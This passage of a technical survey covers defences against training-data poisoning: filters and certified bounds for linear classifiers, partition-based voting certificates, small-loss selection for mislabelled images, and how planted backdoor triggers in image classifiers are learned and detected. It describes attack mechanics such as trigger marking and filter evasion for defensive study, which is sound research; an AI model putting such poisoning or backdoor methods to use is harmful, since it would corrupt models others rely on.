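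A classifier with more freedom can fit a small group of odd examples and still classify the others correctly. A heavy penalty on its weights (strong regularisation) leaves it less room to do both, so it fits some of the clean emails badly. Koh and colleagues conclude that the attacks do not exploit overfitting, the tendency of a flexible model to follow accidents in its training data. If they did, regularisation should have helped.

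The effect varied with the attack. At the weakest setting, error fell below 10 per cent under one attack but still reached 22 per cent under another. Stronger regularisation could also help the training-loss filter, because it produced a classifier that the attacker had not planned for and that gave some false examples high loss. And a 2019 study of image recognition by Demontis and colleagues, which Koh and colleagues discuss, found that attacks did more harm when regularisation was weak. The defenders in that study used no filter and had few training examples relative to the number of inputs.

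### Filters given the true class centres

A filter may fail because the defender fitted it to poisoned data, or because even a correctly fitted filter leaves room for harmful examples. To separate these causes, Steinhardt and colleagues (2017) compared two versions of the centre-based filters, one that used the true class centres and one that estimated them from the mixture of clean and poisoned data. No real defender has the true centres, but one would expect an attack that succeeds against a filter using them to succeed against a filter using any estimate of them too.

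With the true centres, the attacker cannot influence which examples the filter accepts, and this makes it possible to bound the harm from every attack at once. Let n be the number of clean examples, ε the number of false ones divided by n, and F the set of examples that the filter accepts. For any weights θ, define

$$U(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{\text{clean}}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)+\varepsilon\max_{(x,y)\in F}\ell(\theta;x,y)$$

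where ℓ is the hinge loss. This is the total loss at θ if every false example is the worst one that the filter would accept. Training finds the weights with the lowest total loss, so whatever the attacker adds, that total is at most U(θ). Losses are never negative, so the loss on the clean examples alone is no greater. The defender can search for the θ that makes U smallest, and the result is a certificate, a guaranteed limit on the damage.

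The guarantee is approximate because it assumes that loss on the clean training data is close to loss on fresh data, and that the filter doesn't discard clean examples that matter. Computing it also requires the clean data, so it is a tool for judging a defence in advance. Steinhardt and colleagues applied it to MNIST images of the handwritten digits 1 and 7 and to pictures of dogs and fish, in each case with false examples added equal to 30 per cent of the clean ones (23 per cent of the mixture).

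| Data | Error without poisoning | Highest error reached, true centres | Certified limit, true centres | Error reached, estimated centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 against 7 | 1% | 4% | 7% | 40% |
| Dogs against fish | 1% | 4% | 10% | 22% |

For the digits, estimating the centres from poisoned data raised the error an attack could cause from at most 7 per cent to 40 per cent, which is not far from guessing.

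The weak point was the filter that measures distance along the line between the two class centres. Suppose 100 clean examples of class A lie around (0, 0) and 100 of class B around (4, 0). An example labelled A at (6, 5.3) is 6 units from A's centre along the line, beyond the centre of B, and a filter that used the true centres would remove it. If an attacker adds 60 such examples, the average of class A moves to about (2.25, 2). The line from there to B's centre is almost exactly at right angles to the direction of the added examples, so, measured along this line, they are very close to A's estimated centre. Steinhardt and colleagues found that the other filter, which uses plain distance, could not stop the attack on its own.

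When the poisoned examples numbered at most 5 per cent of the clean ones, the estimated centres stayed close enough to the true centres that both image datasets remained certifiably safe.

The filter failed on the IMDB reviews for a different reason. Even when it used the true class centres, an attacker who added 3 per cent poisoned data raised the error from 12 to 23 per cent. The centres of the favourable and unfavourable reviews lie close together, and most of the 89,527 words have little to do with whether the reviewer liked the film. These words enlarge the region that the filter accepts without moving the classes apart. A better estimate of the centres, which the spectral filter might supply, would therefore help with the digits but not with the reviews.

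### Limits of the experiments

The attackers in these experiments know a great deal, which Koh and colleagues justify by the usual security principle that a defence should not depend on secrecy. They also tested attackers who know less. Without access to the test set, the strongest of their three attacks still raised the Enron error to 19.0 per cent, compared with 23.7 per cent with access, and the weakest raised it to 10.9 per cent, compared with 18.3. A wrong guess about the defender's training method mattered more. If the defender made a single quick pass over the data instead of training to the end, or used logistic loss instead of hinge loss, the training-loss filter greatly reduced the damage, because points with a low loss under one classifier can have a high loss under another. The other four filters did not greatly reduce it. Koh and colleagues expect attackers to respond by leaving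 a wider safety margin.

All the models were linear, and the attacks relied on a training problem with a single best solution. In a neural network, the outcome can depend on the random starting weights, so false examples prepared for one training run might fail in the next, or one of them might leave the model stuck in a bad solution. Koh and colleagues leave open how well their attacks would work on neural networks. In line with the certificates, the attacks did much less harm to models trained on the digits or on the dog and fish pictures. A person reading the false emails might also notice that many have the wrong label, since the attacker designed them only to pass automatic filters.

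Koh and colleagues doubt that better anomaly detectors would solve the problem. Even with a perfect description of clean data, a defender can't stop an attacker from shifting the average with ordinary-looking values, which caused the error floor for the normal distribution. They see more promise in methods with provable guarantees, in bounded loss functions (which are harder to minimise), and in small sets of trusted examples. It was an open question whether a defender could rely on a small trusted set without also rejecting unusual but genuine examples.

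### Voting among models trained on separate parts of the data

Another reply gives up looking for false examples and limits how much each one can do. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proposed the following method, which works with neural networks as well as linear models:

1. Assign each training example to one of k parts by a fixed rule that depends only on the example itself, such as the sum of its pixel values.
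2. Train a separate model on each part.
3. To classify a new input, let every model vote and return the class with the most votes.

Adding or removing one training example changes one part, and so at most one vote. If $n_c$ is the number of votes for the winning class c, the prediction cannot change until the attacker has added or removed more than

$$\bar\rho=\left\lfloor\frac{n_c-\max_{c'\neq c}\big(n_{c'}+\mathbf 1_{c'<c}\big)}{2}\right\rfloor$$

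examples. The term $\mathbf 1_{c'<c}$ is 1 if class c′ comes before c in the numbering and 0 otherwise, because ties go to the earlier class. With 30 votes for the winner and 11 for the runner-up, the certificate is 9. Nine changed votes could bring the count to 21 against 20, and only a tenth could reverse it. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, one removal and one addition.

Unlike the certificate in the 2017 paper, this one applies to a single prediction instead of the average error, and it requires no assumptions about how the false examples look or how the clean data are distributed. If the training data already contain up to $\bar\rho$ false additions, the vote is the same as it would have been without them, though it may still be wrong. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds that the guarantee extends to attacks that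 mark test images with a trigger, as long as the trigger works only through poisoned training data.

Levine and Feizi tested the method on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The median certificate in the table is the number of changes that at least half of the test images can withstand while keeping the correct label.

| Data | What the attacker may change | Models | Accuracy without poisoning | Accuracy of one model | Median certificate |
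|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | whole examples | 1,200 | 95.9% | 77.0% | 448 |
| MNIST | whole examples | 3,000 | 93.4% | 49.5% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | whole examples | 50 | 70.2% | 56.4% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | whole examples | 250 | 55.7% | 35.2% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | labels only | 50 | 90.9% | 89.1% | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | labels only | 1,000 | 89.0% | 75.8% | 392 |

With more models, an attacker has to overturn more votes, but each model learns from fewer examples. On MNIST, 3,000 models are each right only half the time, yet their combined vote is still correct on 93 per cent of images. On CIFAR-10, the extra votes from 250 models did not make up for their lower accuracy, and the certificate fell. Nine images out of 50,000, or about one in 5,500, is a very small attack.

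The results improve greatly if the attacker can change only labels. The defender can then learn general features from all the images without their labels, and each model uses its own part of the data only to match labels to those features. For the digits 1 and 7, Levine and Feizi certified 95.5 per cent of test images against 5,952 changed labels out of 13,007. This is consistent with the 2017 paper's 40 per cent error on the same digits, because the attacker in that paper could also choose the images.

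Training required moderate computation for such small networks. At the reported 1.49 minutes per CIFAR-10 model, training 50 takes about 75 minutes on one graphics processor. The 3,000 MNIST models take about 13 hours. Separate machines can share the training, but every prediction requires running all the models.

The loss of accuracy is the more serious drawback. A certificate cannot exceed half the number of models, so if each model trains on m examples, the certified share of the data is at most 1/(2m), however large the data set. To withstand the 124 false emails in the Enron attack, a defender would need at least 248 models, each trained on about 17 emails, and even then only a unanimous vote would be safe. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that every defence faces a similar limit, set by how few clean examples the best learner needs. If the conjecture is true,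 voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided the voting models learn as efficiently as possible.

### Results since 2022

Several later methods obtain larger certificates from the same data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) divides the data more finely and uses each piece in several models. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, drop the assumption that a single changed label can always change a model's vote. They calculate how many label changes it takes to switch each model's vote, then find the fewest changes that would overturn the result. Suppose ten models vote 8 to 2, ties go to the current winner, and each vote takes 40 changed labels to switch. The older certificate is 3 changed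 labels. An attacker must switch four votes, which takes 160 changed labels, so the new certificate is 159.

On CIFAR-10, ten models certified this way withstood a median of up to 26.5 per cent more label changes than 1,000 models with the older certificate. This weakens the case for splitting the data into very small parts. The calculation covers only changed labels, and the main results concern idealised networks of infinite width, for which the effect of each label can be calculated exactly. Mohgaonkar and colleagues still describe voting over separate parts as the leading certified defence against poisoning in general.

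*On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) computes a lower bound on the number of training labels an attacker must change to alter one prediction of a linear classifier. For some handwritten digits in its examples, changing a single label is enough, which an average error rate would not reveal.

Splitting the training data is harder when the examples depend on one another. In a network of linked documents, splitting the documents cuts links that help classify them. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) reports that with more than about 30 parts, the vote was less accurate than a model that ignored the links. Additional training on the models' own predicted labels generally restored accuracy to 70 to 80 per cent. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extends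 voting to language models, but this takes a lot of computation each time the model produces text.

All these certificates hold up to a limited number of false examples, wherever those examples lie, so they protect against an attacker who controls only a few. They offer little protection against structured noise throughout the data set. If 3 per cent of the CIFAR-10 labels were wrong in the same way, each of 50 models would train on about 30 of the errors, and any mistake the models learned from them would win the vote.

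## Image classifiers trained on mislabelled pictures

Image data sets contain false examples even when nobody attacks them, because the people who label pictures make mistakes. These mistakes are usually structured. For example, labellers mislabel cats as dogs far more often than as ships. The main protection is small-loss selection, which relies on neural networks fitting correct labels before wrong ones.

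### Why networks fit correct labels first

A classifier computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Its usual loss, cross-entropy, is $-\ln p_k$, where $p_k$ is the predicted probability of the recorded label k. In training, each example raises the score of its recorded label in proportion to $1-p_k$ and lowers the score of every other class j in proportion to $p_j$.

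Suppose a new network is trained on 100 similar pictures of cats, 70 of them labelled correctly, and initially gives each of ten classes a probability of 10 per cent. Because the pictures are alike, their effects on the scores add up, raising the score for "cat" by 70 − 10 = 60 units. If the 30 wrong labels are spread evenly over the other nine classes, each of those classes gets three or four labels and its score drops by 6 or 7 units. The network therefore first learns to classify all the pictures as cats. Once it fits the correct labels, they have little further effect, and the wrong labels dominate training. The network can fit the wrong labels only by using details that distinguish individual pictures, which takes longer.

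If all 30 wrong labels are "dog", the score for "cat" still rises by 60 units, but the score for "dog" also rises by 20 from the first step. The network then learns the wrong label at the same time as the right one, though less strongly.

This is a sketch, and the known proofs cover much simpler models than the networks people use. In *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion*, Gui, Wang and Tian (2021) cite one proof for networks with a single hidden layer and clustered data, and another for a linear model. In practice the effect is large. When they replaced half the labels in CIFAR-10 with randomly drawn ones, an ordinary network correctly classified 84.9 per cent of clean test pictures at its best point in training and 55.2 per cent at the end.

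Co-teaching, which Bo Han and colleagues published in 2018, is the best-known selection method built on this effect. It trains two networks. From each small batch, each network picks the examples with the lowest loss for the other to train on, so that neither learns from its own choices. At first the networks use nearly every example. The share they drop then rises to a preset level, usually about the estimated share of wrong labels, before they can memorise the mistakes.

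### When wrong labels have the lower loss

Gui and colleagues worked out when selection by loss can succeed. They assume class-dependent noise, in which the chance of each recorded label depends only on the true class. Let $T_{ik}$ be the chance that a picture of class i receives the label k. Cross-entropy is lowest on average when the predicted probabilities equal the actual frequencies, so an ideal network with unlimited data gives every picture of class i the probability $T_{ik}$ for label k. Its loss on that example is

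$$-\ln T_{ik}$$

Suppose 60 per cent of dogs and 30 per cent of cats are labelled "dog". Among the pictures with that label, the real dogs have a loss of 0.51 and the cats a loss of 1.20, so dropping the pictures with the highest losses removes the cats. If 70 per cent of cats are labelled "dog" instead, their loss is 0.36. The wrong labels now fit better than the correct ones, so the same rule removes the dogs first.

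In the second case the ideal network also calls every cat a dog. With ten equally common classes, this alone causes a clean error of 10 per cent, and more data of the same kind can't reduce it. As with the two coins, the pictures and labels would be the same if the animals were an odd breed of dog that people mistook for cats 30 per cent of the time.

Selection can fail even when the ideal network would classify correctly. Suppose 40 per cent of dog pictures are labelled correctly, with the errors spread thinly over other classes, while 55 per cent of cat pictures are labelled correctly and the rest are labelled "dog". The most frequent label is still correct for both animals. Among the pictures labelled "dog", however, the cats have a loss of 0.80 and the dogs 0.92, so selecting the pictures with the lowest loss favours the mislabelled cats. The theorem therefore requires that each class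 receive its own label more often than it receives any other label, and more often than any other class receives that label.

A real network only approximates the ideal one. Gui and colleagues show that the losses stay in the same order as long as no predicted probability is off by more than half the gap between the two frequencies. If the frequencies are 60 and 30 per cent, each probability can be off by up to 0.15. Redrawing 90 per cent of CIFAR-10 labels at random leaves 19 per cent of each class with the correct label and gives 9 per cent to each of the other labels, so the tolerance is only 0.05. At that noise level, only a third of the labels Co-teaching selected were correct, and its final accuracy was 12 per cent, barely better than guessing.

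When the conditions hold, more training data helps by bringing the network closer to the ideal. Gui and colleagues trained on a quarter, a half, three quarters and all of a noisy CIFAR-10 training set. As the training set grew, the gap in loss between correctly and wrongly labelled pictures widened, and selection became more precise. When they broke the conditions by giving half or more of a class's pictures the same wrong label, many wrongly labelled pictures had lower losses than correctly labelled ones.

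### Errors that depend on the picture

People mislabel cats that look like dogs more often than other cats, but the average error rate for the class doesn't show this difference.

Suppose a set contains 5,000 cats and 5,000 dogs, and 500 of the labels (5 per cent) are wrong. All the errors occur on 600 cats that people call dogs 70 per cent of the time and 200 dogs that people call cats 40 per cent of the time. People label only 8.4 per cent of all the cats as dogs, so the class averages easily meet both conditions. However, an ideal network learns the label frequencies for each kind of picture.

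| Pictures | Recorded label | Number | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confusing cats | cat (correct) | 180 | 1.20 |
| Confusing dogs | cat (wrong) | 80 | 0.92 |
| Confusing dogs | dog (correct) | 120 | 0.51 |
| Confusing cats | dog (wrong) | 420 | 0.36 |
| All others | correct | 9,200 | 0 |

Dropping the 500 examples with the highest loss removes 300 correct labels and only 200 wrong ones. Every correctly labelled confusing cat is gone, and the 300 confusing cats that remain are all labelled "dog". It works somewhat better to select separately within each recorded label and drop exactly as many examples as are mislabelled there. This removes 200 correct labels and 300 wrong ones, but most of the remaining confusing cats are still labelled "dog".

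Losses of this kind can also lead a selection rule to discard correct labels on pictures that are merely unusual.

### Random and systematic errors compared

In 2018, Shen and Sanghavi made one of the early comparisons of random label errors with systematic ones, where all mislabelled pictures in a class get the same wrong label. They used alternating trimming, retraining the network from scratch in each round and keeping a share of the pictures 5 percentage points below the true share of correct labels. They used a twentieth of MNIST because the full set is too easy to show differences. Only two noise levels have results for both kinds of error. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

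| Data | Correct labels | Errors | Plain training | Trimming | Trained on correct labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90% | random | 92.5 | 92.4 | 93.2 |
| MNIST | 90% | systematic | 92.4 | 92.7 | 93.2 |
| MNIST | 70% | random | 91.2 | 91.1 | 92.8 |
| MNIST | 70% | systematic | 80.7 | 89.2 | 92.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | random | 86.1 | 90.3 | 91.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | systematic | 86.6 | 90.0 | 91.7 |
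| CIFAR-10 | 70% | random | 73.6 | 88.2 | 90.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 70% | systematic | 73.5 | 87.1 | 90.7 |

Systematic errors did clearly more harm only on MNIST with 70 per cent correct labels. In the other comparisons the difference was about one point or less, and with 90 per cent correct labels systematic errors sometimes did less harm.

When 60 per cent of the labels were correct and the errors were systematic, trimming raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 62.0 to 81.0 per cent, 9 points below a network trained on the correct labels alone. On MNIST it raised accuracy from 66.7 to 74.3 per cent after one round and to 85.0 after five. The formula of Gui and colleagues explains why trimming still worked. In each class, 60 per cent of the pictures kept the correct label and 40 per cent received the same wrong one, so an ideal network would have had a loss of 0.51 on the first group and 0.92 on the second.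 The two losses would be equal if the split were 50 per cent each.

Gui and colleagues tested Co-teaching on CIFAR-10 with three patterns of label error. In the scattered pattern, they redrew labels at random from all ten classes. In the shifted pattern, they gave part of each class the label of the next class in the list. The third pattern imitates human mistakes and affects only five classes, with trucks labelled as automobiles, birds as airplanes, deer as horses, and cats and dogs as each other. The noise settings mean different things in each pattern, so the table gives the share of all labels that were wrong instead. Precision is the share of selected labels that were correct, and accuracy is measured at the end of training.

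| Wrong labels | Pattern | Co-teaching's precision | Plain accuracy | Co-teaching's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | scattered | 98.6% | 86.7% | 90.4% |
| 10% | shifted | 98.0% | 85.6% | 90.7% |
| 10% | five classes | 96.6% | 84.9% | 89.6% |
| 20% | shifted | 95.6% | 78.8% | 89.0% |
| 20% | five classes | 90.6% | 75.8% | 77.8% |
| 27% | scattered | 95.3% | 72.1% | 89.0% |
| 30% | shifted | 93.4% | 67.7% | 87.2% |
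| 40% | shifted | 81.4% | 56.1% | 71.8% |
| 45% | scattered | 92.3% | 55.2% | 85.1% |

When about 10 per cent of the labels are wrong, the pattern of errors hardly matters. At 20 per cent, Co-teaching is 11 percentage points less accurate when the errors fall on only five classes, because 40 per cent of the labels in those classes are wrong. Co-teaching also does much better with 45 per cent scattered errors than with 40 per cent shifted ones, although plain training reaches about the same accuracy with both.

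Precision falls faster on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and a tenth as many pictures per class as CIFAR-10. With 40 per cent shifted errors, 65.2 per cent of the selected labels were correct, compared with 60 per cent for a random choice. With 40 per cent scattered errors, 92.3 per cent were correct. Plain training, by contrast, ended slightly more accurate with shifted errors (44.4 per cent) than with scattered ones (42.0 per cent).

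Stopping training early can work as well as selecting which pictures to train on. Gui and colleagues also recorded each method's accuracy at the point in training where it did best on 5,000 held-out pictures. With 20 per cent errors in five classes, plain training reached 86.6 per cent and Co-teaching 80.6 per cent. With 40 per cent shifted errors, plain training reached 83.2 per cent and Co-teaching 78.2 per cent.

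### Aerial photographs and sewers

Many pictures need several labels. An image from inside a sewer may show both a crack and roots, so each possible defect is marked present or absent. Chelouche, Lachaize and colleagues (2024) adapted Co-teaching to such data in *When the Small-Loss Trick is Not Enough*. They first tested it on 2,100 aerial photographs of land use with 17 possible labels, about a fifth of which are present in a typical photograph.

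The experiments used two kinds of noise, each of which made 20 per cent of the marks wrong. Naive noise flips marks at random. Most marks are "absent", so most of these errors add objects that are not in the picture. Complex noise removes half of the correct "present" marks for each kind of object and adds equally many false ones, so each label remains as common as before. The scores below are mean average precision, which is 100 for a model that ranks every picture containing an object above every picture without it.

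| Training | Clean labels | Naive noise | Complex noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 80.9 | 49.0 | 40.1 |
| Co-teaching | 79.9 | 72.8 | 41.9 |
| Perfect removal of wrong marks | – | 79.9 | 78.5 |

Selection recovered most of the lost accuracy under naive noise and almost none under complex noise. The last row shows that enough correct labels remained in both cases, so Co-teaching failed under complex noise because it could not find the wrong ones. Under naive noise, up to 98 per cent of the labels it kept were correct. Under complex noise, that share peaked just under 85 per cent, compared with 80 per cent before selection, and dropping more labels only shrank the training set.

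Gui's formula, applied to each mark separately, accounts for part of this. Under naive noise, every correct mark has an ideal loss of 0.22 and every wrong one 1.61. Under complex noise, an object that is present is marked correctly half the time and missed half the time, so both marks have a loss of 0.69 and nothing separates them. The added false objects still have a high loss of 2.08. An ideal network could therefore reach a precision of about 94 per cent, which leaves much of the shortfall unexplained. (Chelouche and colleagues also used a modified loss, so the figures are only a guide.)

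They then used 249,093 real sewer images with labels from old inspection reports, training on 70 per cent of them. The labels contain errors because inspectors disagree and because the camera does not always show the defect they reported. Eight experts relabelled 6,131 test images for 12 kinds of defect. Plain training scored 56.0 and Co-teaching 55.7. Their own method, which also corrects a label when the networks consistently predict a different one, scored 56.6. They conclude that real noise resembles complex noise more than naive noise. This is weak evidence about the noise itself, because the differences are small and nobody knows how many of the training labels are wrong. But the results do show that the large gain from selection under naive noise did not carry over to real labels.

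### Labels from paid workers

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, measured human labelling errors by paying Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to relabel the training pictures of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, whose correct labels are known. Three workers labelled each CIFAR-10 picture, and about 18 per cent of their labels were wrong. Taking the majority label, with ties broken at random, reduced this to 9 per cent. Wei and colleagues also made a harder "worst" set, which uses a wrong label wherever any of the three workers gave one, and 40 per cent of its labels are wrong. On CIFAR-100, where one worker labelled each picture, 40 per cent of the labels were wrong.

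The workers' errors tended to fall on the same pictures. If the three had erred independently and chosen among the wrong labels at random, the majority vote would have been wrong on about 6 per cent of pictures instead of 9. All three labels were identical for 60.3 per cent of pictures and correct for 59.8 per cent, so all three workers chose the same wrong label on about 240 of the 50,000 pictures.

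To test whether errors depend on the picture, Wei and colleagues sorted each class into five groups of similar pictures and compared the errors in each group with artificial errors that had the same class averages. The groups differed far more than chance would explain. For some CIFAR-100 classes, including pine trees, shrews and streetcars, the most common label was wrong, so the conditions for selection fail even on average. Some "wrong" labels are arguably right. For example, many workers chose "man" for a picture of a man holding a flatfish, whose official label is "flatfish".

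They then trained the same network on the human labels and on artificial labels with the same class averages. The table gives accuracy with human labels and, in brackets, how much higher it was with artificial ones. Co-teaching+ is a later version of Co-teaching that keeps the two networks from becoming too alike. DivideMix also selects examples by loss, but it still trains on the suspect pictures, without their labels.

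| Method | CIFAR-10, one worker (17% wrong) | CIFAR-10, worst labels (40% wrong) | CIFAR-100 (40% wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 85.0 (+6.0) | 77.7 (+9.0) | 55.5 (+1.2) |
| Co-teaching+ | 89.7 (+0.9) | 83.3 (+2.6) | 57.9 (−0.6) |
| DivideMix | 95.2 (+0.4) | 92.6 (+0.3) | 71.1 (+0.7) |

On CIFAR-10, human labelling errors hurt plain training much more than artificial ones. Wei and colleagues found that networks also memorise human errors more readily, and attributed this to people mislabelling ambiguous pictures. With sample selection the difference mostly disappears, and on CIFAR-100 Co-teaching+ did slightly better with the human labels than with artificial ones. So selection does not necessarily fail when errors depend on the picture. How often the wrong label is the majority for a given kind of picture matters, and on CIFAR-10 it apparently rarely was.

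### How far newer methods close the gap

In *A Second-Order Approach to Learning with Instance-Dependent Label Noise*, Zhu, Liu and Liu (2020) created a harsher kind of picture-dependent noise. They drew a random direction for each class. A picture's true class and its position along these directions determined its chance of each wrong label. Accuracies are in per cent, each taken at the point in training that scored best on the clean test set, which favours methods that would later memorise the errors.

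| Data | Wrong labels | Plain training | Co-teaching | CORES² | CAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 85.5 | 88.9 | 91.1 | 92.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 40% | 76.2 | 73.0 | 83.7 | 85.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 60% | 59.8 | 62.5 | 77.7 | 79.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20% | 57.8 | 43.3 | 66.5 | 69.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 40% | 41.2 | 23.2 | 59.0 | 63.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60% | 25.7 | 12.6 | 38.6 | 43.6 |

On CIFAR-100, Co-teaching did worse than plain training at every noise level. Gui and colleagues found that it clearly beat plain training on the same dataset at 20 per cent noise, but they used a different network as well as scattered errors, so the noise may not be the only reason for the poor result here.

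CORES² changes the loss. From the ordinary loss on an example it subtracts a multiple β of the average loss the network would have on that picture if someone drew the label at random from all the recorded labels:

$$\ell(f(x),\tilde y)-\beta\,\mathbb E_{\tilde Y}\big[\ell(f(x),\tilde Y)\big]$$

Here $f(x)$ is the network's prediction for picture $x$, $\tilde y$ is the recorded label, and $\tilde Y$ is the randomly drawn label. The subtracted term favours confident predictions, so the network is less likely to spread probability across all the labels recorded for similar pictures.

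Zhu and colleagues' method, CAL, corrects a side effect of such losses. With two classes, the losses weight a group of pictures in proportion to $1-e_+-e_-$, where $e_+$ and $e_-$ are the error rates for the two classes in that group. If easy pictures have 10 per cent errors in each class and hard ones have 40 per cent, the factors are 0.8 and 0.2, so a hard picture counts a quarter as much as an easy one. CAL estimates how the error rate and the loss vary together, and adjusts the loss to remove the imbalance. It needs rough estimates of the correct labels, but the worst-case guarantee improves as long as more than half of those estimates are right.

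The gains were smaller on Clothing1M, a set of a million pictures of clothes, about 38 per cent of which have real-world labelling errors. Plain training reached 68.9 per cent accuracy, Co-teaching 69.2, CORES² 73.2 and CAL 74.2.

Gui and colleagues improved the selection rule by averaging each example's loss over all of training, because the loss at any one moment fluctuates, and by comparing examples only within the same recorded label. With 20 per cent label errors in five classes, these changes raised precision from 90.6 to 95.0 per cent, and the comparison within labels accounted for most of the gain. They then also trained on the rejected pictures without their labels, as DivideMix does, and reached a final accuracy of 90.6 per cent, compared with 77.8 per cent for Co-teaching. Their experiments assume that the noise rates are known.

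On the human labels, these combined methods avoid most of the accuracy loss. With the worst CIFAR-10 labels, plain training loses 15 percentage points of accuracy compared with clean labels, and DivideMix loses 3. On CIFAR-100, the drops are 21 and 6 points.

In *No Unique Minimizer, No Problem*, Majumdar, Deo and colleagues (2026) study S-divergences, a family of robust losses that limit the influence of any one example, much as the Huber loss does in regression. They prove that the trained classifier approaches the best fit to the distribution behind the data as the sample grows, even though many parameter settings give the same classifier. In their experiments, the losses maintained accuracy on clean data and were competitive with existing robust methods.

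Consistency in this sense does not prevent errors when most of the labels for a kind of image are wrong. With the density power divergence, one member of the family, as with cross-entropy, the average loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the frequencies of the recorded labels. If people label a certain kind of cat as a dog 70 per cent of the time, a network trained with this loss on enough of their labels will give "dog" a probability of about 70 per cent for those cats. Correcting this error requires information from outside the training set, such as labels from experts.

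## Image classifiers with planted triggers

In a backdoor attack on an image classifier, the attacker puts the same small mark, called a trigger, on a few training pictures and gives them all the same false label, such as "deer". The trained network labels almost any marked picture "deer", but it classifies unmarked pictures as well as a network trained without the marked pictures.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, tested planted triggers on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training pictures in each of its ten classes. In many of their tests, 250 marked training pictures were enough to make the network give the attacker's label to more than 90 per cent of marked test pictures. In one such test, the attack succeeded on 99.8 per cent of marked pictures, and the network classified 92.6 per cent of unmarked ones correctly, compared with 92.7 per cent for a network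 trained on clean data.

A network's error on clean test pictures is almost no help in telling whether it has a backdoor, because those pictures do not contain the mark. Using more of them does not help. Very large attacks do raise clean error somewhat. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) reports that marking a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training pictures lowered accuracy on unmarked test pictures from 89 to about 84 per cent. But attackers rarely need to mark that many. Of the six attacks the paper tested at lower rates, four succeeded almost every time with only 0.5 per cent of the pictures marked.

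### High loss or low loss

Trimming can remove a backdoor only if the marked pictures have high loss, and the evidence on this conflicts. Shen and Sanghavi added 250 marked pictures to CIFAR-10 and found that early in training the network was less accurate on them than on clean ones. They ran alternating trimming, keeping the 98 per cent of pictures with the lowest loss, for four rounds that stopped early and one full round. In four attacks, the success rate on marked pictures fell from 96–98 per cent to 0.1–1.3 per cent. Accuracy on unmarked pictures changed by at most about half a percentage point, although trimming dropped about 1,000 pictures, at least 750 of them clean. The defence performed poorly without early stopping.

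Li and colleagues found the opposite. They marked a tenth of the pictures in nine ways and tracked the average loss on marked and clean pictures separately. In all nine, the loss on the marked pictures fell much faster during the first few passes through the data, and in six it was close to zero after two passes. They point out that Shen and Sanghavi had tested only one simple kind of attack. But Li and colleagues' nine included that kind, and the network learned it quickly there too, so the kind of attack cannot fully explain the conflicting results.

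The number of marked pictures may matter more. Li and colleagues used about 5,000, twenty times as many as Shen and Sanghavi. A rough calculation like the one for mislabelled cats shows how this could reverse the order. At the start of training, the network gives each of ten classes a probability of 10 per cent, and every example raises the score of its recorded label by one unit relative to any other label. Suppose the data contain 5,000 ordinary horses and 250 marked horses labelled "deer". The shape of a horse pushes the network towards "horse" by 5,000 − 250 = 4,750 units, while the mark pushes it towards "deer" by only 250. The network therefore classifies the marked horses as horses at first, so their loss is high. It learns the mark later, once it fits the ordinary horses and they stop dominating the updates.

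Now suppose that 5,000 pictures, 500 from each class, carry the mark and the label "deer", which leaves 4,500 ordinary horses. The shape pushes towards "horse" by 4,000 units and the mark pushes towards "deer" by 5,000, so the marked horses have a lower loss from the first steps. This assumes that the network learns the mark as easily as the shape. Making the mark more conspicuous would have the same effect as marking more pictures.

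Other experiments fit this account. Li and colleagues tested the simple attack with 1, 5 and 10 per cent of the data marked and found that the loss on marked pictures fell faster when there were more of them. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a comparison of many attacks and defences, reports that networks usually learn marked pictures faster than clean ones, and that more or stronger marks increase the difference. It also reports exceptions for the simple attack, in which the trigger worked although the marked training pictures had no lower loss than the clean ones. The number of marked pictures is a likely explanation, but it is not established, because the two original studies also differ in other ways, including the marks they used.

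It also matters when the defender measures the loss. If every marked picture in a large data set has the label "deer", an ideal network gives that label a probability of 1 for marked pictures, so their loss is zero by the formula of Gui and colleagues. More data from the same source makes the false examples fit better. Ambiguous clean pictures keep a positive loss, so a defender who trims late in training removes those first. This would explain why Shen and Sanghavi needed to stop early.

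Shen and Sanghavi's network was slow to fit the marked pictures, yet without a defence the triggers worked at least 96 per cent of the time. This suggests that Li and colleagues go too far in treating fast learning as a basic weakness of backdoors. They argue that a trigger that is hard to learn would work less well or need more marked pictures.

### Acting on the lowest losses

Even when marked pictures have the lower average loss, picking the pictures with the lowest loss is not a reliable way to find them. With a tenth of the pictures marked, Li and colleagues set aside the 1 per cent with the lowest loss after 20 passes of ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, only 26 per cent of these were marked, compared with 10 per cent for a random choice. By that time, many clean pictures also had a low loss. Their method therefore widens the gap before selecting:

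1. For 20 passes, train as usual on pictures with a loss above 0.5, but reverse the update for pictures below it. (A loss of 0.5 means that the network gives the recorded label a probability of about 61 per cent.) Clean pictures are held near this level, while the loss on marked ones drops too fast for the reversed updates to stop it.
2. Set aside the 1 per cent of pictures with the lowest loss. Against the simple attack, all of these were marked.
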